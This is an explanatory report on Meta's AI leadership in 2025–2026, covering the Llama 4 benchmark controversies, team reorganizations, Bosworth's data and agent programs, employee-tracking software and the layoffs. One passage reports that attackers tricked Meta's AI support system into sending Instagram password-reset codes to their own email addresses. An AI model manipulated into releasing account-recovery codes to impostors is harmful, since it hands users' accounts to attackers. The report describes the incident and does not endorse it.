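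The Decoder (2025) reported that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on an index of seven tests, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek's V3. When the firm changed how it marked multiple-choice answers, Maverick rose to 50 and Scout from 36 to 43. Maverick also cost as little as a tenth as much to use as GPT-4o. These results suggest that Maverick was a good, inexpensive model, though not quite as good as Meta had claimed.

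The claim about long texts held up much worse. Fiction.live, a website for interactive stories, tests whether a model can follow a plot, including what each character knows at a given point. At 120,000 tokens, just over 1 percent of Scout's advertised limit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent. Meta had trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to handle longer ones. Part of Meta's evidence was a test of finding a planted piece of text, which is much easier than understanding a story.

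Al-Dahle replied that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that the services hosting them needed several days to get their software right. This could explain why the same model did well on one service and badly on another. He also denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, writing that "we would never do that". No evidence has emerged to contradict him. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that models trained on large amounts of public data often pick up some test questions anyway, whichever company builds them.

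### The LMArena dispute

The most damaging criticism concerned LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score similar to a chess rating. Meta announced that Maverick had scored 1417, which put it second, and in the same sentence attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Researchers soon established that this was not the version people could download.

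LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Meta's experimental model tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and voters liked them. When LMArena adjusted for style, the model fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable Maverick later entered the ranking in 32nd place. The Decoder cautioned against reading too much into that position, since the scores were close together and some older models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, 30 places is a large drop, and Meta had cited the higher score in its announcement.

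LMArena criticized Meta and changed its rules. "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers," it wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Meta answered that it experimented with many custom versions, that the one it had entered was optimized for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open model. Meta had broken no explicit rule and had labeled the entry as experimental, but it did not explain in its reply why it had advertised Maverick with a different version's score.

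Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before Llama 4's release. The site let a few large companies do this and publish only the scores they liked. The paper also named Google, OpenAI and Amazon as beneficiaries. The practice inflates results even if all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck and the company can pick the luckiest. If 27 equally good models each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models in the ranking. Their count doesn't show how Meta chose the version it advertised, but it fits the company's statement that it tried many.

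LeCun was blunter, telling the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first one, so he may not have known this firsthand. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, which was about training on test questions. Bosworth did not address the benchmarks when he discussed Llama 4 in January 2026, but he called the model a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything", according to a post by Heath quoted in Finviz (2026).

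### Behemoth and the split of May 2025

In mid-May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth a second time, from June to the fall or later. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers had struggled to improve the model enough over earlier ones, and some doubted it would live up to Meta's public claims. Senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team and were considering a shake-up of the group. Meta declined to comment. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta had never publicly committed to a release date and planned about $72 billion of capital spending that year, most of it for AI.

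According to the same *Journal* report, 11 of the first LLaMA's 14 authors had left. Business Insider named the three who remained as Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*. Several of the others had joined Mistral, and Aurélien Rodriguez had gone to Cohere. Cox can't fairly be blamed for all of these departures, because the authors came from FAIR, which he did not oversee until January 2024, and Bosworth was already talking about the departures to Mistral in December 2023. The losses may still have hurt Llama 4, because few people had experience building such models.

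On 27 May Cox divided the GenAI group in two. Connor Hayes, a vice president of product, would lead AI Products, which would be responsible for the Meta AI assistant, the AI Studio tool for making custom chatbots, and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would jointly lead AGI Foundations, which would build Llama and work on reasoning, voice and multimedia. FAIR stayed separate, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations.

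Cox wrote that he wanted to give each half "more ownership" and make them less dependent on each other, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Meta cut no jobs, and none of the executives left. Separating the two kinds of work made some sense, since a team that has to fix the assistant every week has little time for a model that takes months to train. But it is hard to see how this addressed the problems with Llama 4, because Al-Dahle, who had led the group that built it, was still in charge of Llama.

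### How Cox's oversight ended

Cox's new structure lasted just under five weeks. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which took in the company's existing AI businesses and projects, as Fortune (2025) reported. He appointed Alexandr Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang, a founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data, had joined Meta that month as part of its $14 billion investment in Scale AI.

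In August Meta divided MSL into four groups and dissolved AGI Foundations. Al-Dahle and Frenkel moved to "strategic projects" and would report directly to Wang, according to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. FAIR became one of the four groups, under Robert Fergus. Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software site GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. Hayes had already moved to Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Wang's group, TBD Lab, took over the large language models and soon stopped working toward a public release of Behemoth, according to *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*.

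CNBC reported in December 2025 that Cox no longer helped run Meta's AI work, but other outlets described its report in different terms. Benzinga's *Meta Resets AI, Hardware Plans* said Zuckerberg had "removed" Cox from the AI division. Benzinga had asked Meta for comment and was waiting for an answer. DigiTimes, citing CNBC's internal sources, called the change an "exit" from the AI leadership team and connected it to Meta's growing doubts about open models. DeepSeek had used Llama's published design, and some people at Meta now preferred to keep new models private.

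Cox's biography on Meta's website still listed the Generative AI and AI Research organizations under him in 2026, but it is almost certainly out of date. Its wording fits the arrangement that began in January 2024, when he oversaw both GenAI and FAIR. By the end of August 2025, GenAI no longer existed as he had run it, and FAIR was part of MSL.

Cox's oversight therefore most likely ended on 30 June 2025, when Wang took charge of the new division. Cox was certainly still organizing the group on 27 May, and its former leaders were reporting to Wang by late August. Al-Dahle's reporting line between those dates is less clear.

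The reason is harder to settle. LeCun said that Zuckerberg was upset about Llama 4, "lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI organization. He did not name Cox, though Cox was responsible for it. Tan (2025) reported in *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* that Zuckerberg also wanted the new researchers kept apart from Meta's bureaucracy and seated next to his office. A chief AI officer with such close access to Zuckerberg would have left little for Cox to oversee even if Llama 4 had gone well. The disappointment over Llama 4 probably explains why Zuckerberg wanted a new division. Cox kept Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, the apps in which most people used the models Wang's division built.

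## Bosworth and Cox since the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs

In March 2026, nine months after Cox lost his oversight of AI, Bosworth gained two large AI responsibilities, though neither gave him control of the models. He took charge of a new engineering organization that supplies data to Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and of a program to have Meta's employees work through AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision.

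### Who oversees what

According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), Alexandr Wang was still chief AI officer and head of MSL in October 2026, when he and Zuckerberg gave a long podcast interview about the division. Bosworth is still chief technology officer and head of Reality Labs. His official Meta biography, *Andrew 'Boz' Bosworth*, also lists him as leader of the Agent Transformation Accelerator (ATA), whose purposes include "accelerating improvements to Meta's core models". Applied AI Engineering, the new data organization, also reports up to him.

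Cox's current responsibilities are less clear. He was still chief product officer in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *'It's literally the gulag'*, and was speaking to Instagram's employees about their work, which fits the responsibility for the apps that he kept in 2025. His role may have changed in the second half of 2026. On 28 September, Meta (2026) announced a new Enterprise Platform to help businesses use AI and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run it. It is unclear whom Desai reports to or whether he took over any of Cox's responsibilities.

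### Applied AI Engineering

The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the new organization in March 2026, citing an internal memo by Maher Saba, a vice president in Reality Labs. Saba would lead it and report to Bosworth, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. "Building great models isn't just about researchers and compute," he wrote in the memo, quoted in eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI 'Data Engine' Teams to Train Smarter Models*. He argued that models also need real-world data, feedback and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

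Saba planned two teams, one to build interfaces and tools and the other to carry out tasks, generate data from them and evaluate the models. The second team's results would go back to the researchers who train the models. To make a model better at repairing software, for example, engineers in the second team could collect realistic faults, write good repairs and judge the model's attempts. MSL could then train the next version on the repairs and judgments, and hold back some of the faults to test whether it had improved. Much of the work was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

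Saba also asked engineers elsewhere in the company to write at least one code change a week, according to Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*. The request was part of a push to get thousands of engineers using MetaCode, Meta's in-house coding agent. Meta hoped that their everyday use would improve its models' coding, where it trailed Anthropic and OpenAI.

Meta said that the new unit did not reduce Wang's role, NDTV reported. That is plausible, since MSL kept the models, but Bosworth now controlled much of the human labor that went into improving them. In 2022 he had broken up a central AI organization because its work often failed to reach the product teams. Applied AI had to manage a similar handover in the other direction, because thousands of engineers outside MSL had to produce material that the researchers inside it could use.

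Most unusually, Saba's teams would have up to 50 employees per manager, double what management experts usually treat as the limit, according to *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026). André Spicer, a professor of organizational behavior in London, told Zillman that it was "going to end in tragedy". He accepted that software engineers can work with little supervision because they coordinate with one another, but he worried that managers would burn out and give what attention they had to the loudest people, while junior employees got none.

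Spicer put the best team size at about seven. Applied AI soon had 6,500 people. An organization of that size would need about 130 managers at the lowest level with one for every 50 employees, and more than 900 with one for every seven.

### AI for Work and the Agent Transformation Accelerator

Later in March, Bosworth also took over AI for Work, the program to spread AI tools through Meta's workforce. Guy Rosen led it before him, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta puts CTO Andrew Bosworth in charge of "AI For Work"* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Bosworth confirmed the appointment in a post on X, quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta CTO Leads Efforts to Equip Workforce With AI Tools*. He wrote that working with the tools reminded him of learning to code as a teenager. It felt "like a secret superpower", and he wanted people in every role to have that feeling.

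Employees also had reason to use AI because Meta already counted it in their performance reviews, as Semafor's *Meta ramps up AI adoption push* (2026) noted on the day Bosworth's appointment became public. According to The Next Web, some engineers began using tokens for the sake of it when they learned that reviews would take account of how many they used. The Information reported that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. For a workforce of about 80,000, that is roughly 750 million tokens each, far more text than anybody could read. Heavy use can be productive when agents work through large amounts of code, but a token count measures computing use and is a poor guide to the quality of the results. At least part of this problem predated Bosworth's appointment.

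In a memo of 20 April, Bosworth called the program by a new name, the Agent Transformation Accelerator, and described its aim in more radical terms. He wanted a company in which "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct and review them, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The agents would identify where people had felt the need to step in, and do better the next time. Business Today (2026) reported that he expected some tasks to stop involving people altogether. He also wanted large teams with few or no managers, and working prototypes instead of planning documents.

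In March he had presented AI as a way to make each employee more capable. By April, employees were to supervise software that did much of their work and learned from their corrections. Employees who keep their jobs might welcome both ideas, but Meta confirmed a large round of layoffs that same week.

### The Model Capability Initiative

Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to its staff on 21 April, the day after Bosworth's memo. The company would install software on the computers of employees in the United States to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and to take occasional snapshots of their screens. The memo announcing MCI, posted in a channel for MSL's staff, explained that Meta's models were still poor at ordinary computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Models can learn to program from the code people have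 published, but almost nobody publishes records of their mouse movements. Wang had complained of the same shortage in 2024, when he ran Scale AI, saying that the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities he wanted in models was "actually a lack of data", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

MCI seems to have come from Wang's side of the company, since an AI research scientist announced it to MSL. But Bosworth had just told employees that Meta would collect more data about their work, and he answered many of their questions. When one asked how to opt out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." He told people worried about their health or financial information that the tool could record Gmail and suggested that they not check personal email at work. He also said the project had passed a privacy review of "the usual kind".

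A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company would use the data only to train models, never to assess performance, and had safeguards for "sensitive content". He did not tell Reuters which kinds of data the safeguards would exclude. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, said no federal law in the United States limits this kind of surveillance. European law is much stricter, and Meta did not run the program in Europe. Staff objected on privacy grounds, and some also feared that they were training their own replacements. That fear was hard to dismiss because Bosworth's stated aim was for agents to do most of the work.

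More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against MCI. On 2 June Meta partly relented, letting employees pause the recording for 30 minutes and allowing some to ask for an exemption, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). The company still told employees it was "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch", in a memo quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*.

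Less than three weeks later, on 22 June, Meta paused the program because anybody at the company could have read sensitive data about its employees, including private conversations and performance records, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* added that the data allegedly included unencrypted tax and medical information, and that some employees still saw the software running during the pause. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed anything. Even so, the mistake supported the employees' main objection and undermined Bosworth's assurance about the privacy review.

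By mid-September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the program was still off. Meta called it suspended and indicated that participation would be voluntary if it resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings.

### Layoffs, transfers and revolt

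In April Meta confirmed that it would lay off a tenth of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. It said the cuts were for efficiency, in a year when it planned to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure. Soon afterwards it said it would reassign about another 7,000 employees, according to Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era*. Many of the transfers came first, and the layoffs followed within days, in the second half of May. Some managers who kept their jobs had to give up their teams and return to individual technical work, according to the headline of IBTimes UK's *Managers Who Survived Meta's Massive AI Layoff Forced to Switch*.

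Meta's engineers had usually chosen their own teams, but Saba told them in a memo seen by Reuters that these transfers were not optional. People transferred against their will began to call themselves draftees. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, reported that Meta had reassigned 30 to 50 percent of the engineers on its core product, infrastructure and security teams. He estimated that one in five or six Meta engineers might now be labeling data full time. His estimate seems to count everyone in Applied AI, so it is probably too high if Saba kept to his plan to have one team build tools. Still, the share was large enough to weaken other parts of the company, very likely including the apps Cox oversaw.

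On 30 May attackers took over Instagram accounts, some of them prominent. They reportedly tricked Meta's AI support system into sending password-reset codes to their own email addresses. Orosz linked the company's poor response to the loss of security staff. That seems plausible, though the basic fault was in the support system, and a full security team might have missed it too.

In June an employee interrupted a livestream open to thousands of colleagues and asked the hosts to pass on an insult to a senior executive. WIRED obtained a recording and interviewed people in Applied AI, one of whom said, "It's literally the gulag." The comparison is grotesque for well-paid engineers. They were complaining because Meta had hired them to build products and then moved them without their consent to work they considered menial.

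Bosworth answered in a memo to staff on 15 June, writing that morale was close to the worst he had seen in twenty years at the company and comparing it with the period of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Some reports said that he called the reorganization itself "atrocious". Tech Brew reported, probably more accurately, that he admitted to an "atrocious job" of introducing and explaining the plan, and that the company stood by the plan. Better communication might have spared people some anxiety, but the transfers would still have been involuntary.

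Zuckerberg also wrote to employees that month, conceding that the changes had "caused distress". He promised no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 and moved to limit the number of employees per manager. He also offered larger budgets for team events and a hackathon, which many employees disliked. The first two measures addressed real complaints, so Tech Brew undersold the remedies when it summed them up as social events and better snacks. It is unclear whether Meta let the draftees return to their old teams.

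Bosworth's other organization lost a leader in the same week as his memo. The News International's *Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026), citing a memo seen by Reuters, reported that Emily Dalton Smith, head of product for AI for Work, was leaving only months after taking the job.

Hale (2026) reported in *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again* that by September Meta was asking some employees to return to management because it needed more managers for its AI work. Within about six months, Meta had therefore begun to move away from the flat structure that Saba announced in March, much as Spicer had predicted. Applied AI may still have helped the models. In October Wang and Zuckerberg were promoting a new model, Muse Wonder, and its strengths in coding, which Saba's engineers had been working to improve. Outsiders cannot tell how much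 the engineers' data contributed.

### What Bosworth and Cox have said

Cox criticised the upheaval more openly than Bosworth did. At a meeting for Instagram's staff in June, he spoke of the "insanity of this company" and compared their recent work to a marathon in a hailstorm, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Literally the Gulag'*. He praised them for launching features and serving nearly two billion users despite these conditions. He also said that he needed to get back in touch with the company and "not be overearnest" about the power of AI, which was "neither god, nor is it the devil". He was speaking to tired people whose employer had spent months telling them that AI would transform their work, and he was mostly admitting that its leaders had overdone it, not giving a considered view of AI's dangers.

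Bosworth kept arguing for more output. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* that when an employee asked in August whether the time saved by AI could become time off, Bosworth called the question "very dumb". He wanted people to use the gains to build "cooler stuff". This makes sense for a company trying to catch up with its competitors. But Meta had cut a tenth of its staff three months earlier, and it was reasonable for the remaining employees to ask what they would get out of working faster.

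In December Bosworth said that Apple trailed its competitors in data, computing power, talent and models, and that this could make it more willing to work with outside partners, according to EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple's AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation*. He added that some Apple employees were considering new jobs. Bosworth has an interest in making these claims, since Meta and Apple compete for staff and customers.

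Zuckerberg and Wang have said more about where the technology should lead. In the October interview, they argued for putting superintelligence "in the hands of billions" of people. John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, published the interview as Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*. Zuckerberg recalled preparing to commit $100 billion or more before he had seen the new models. Witman reported that Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". With that much money committed, Zuckerberg had a strong financial reason to keep going, and in September 2026 he rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development.

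Cox's position on a slowdown is unclear, as is Bosworth's current position. Bosworth rejected a halt in 2023, but he also thought then that language models could not reason or plan. His program at Meta now depends on agents that can do both.
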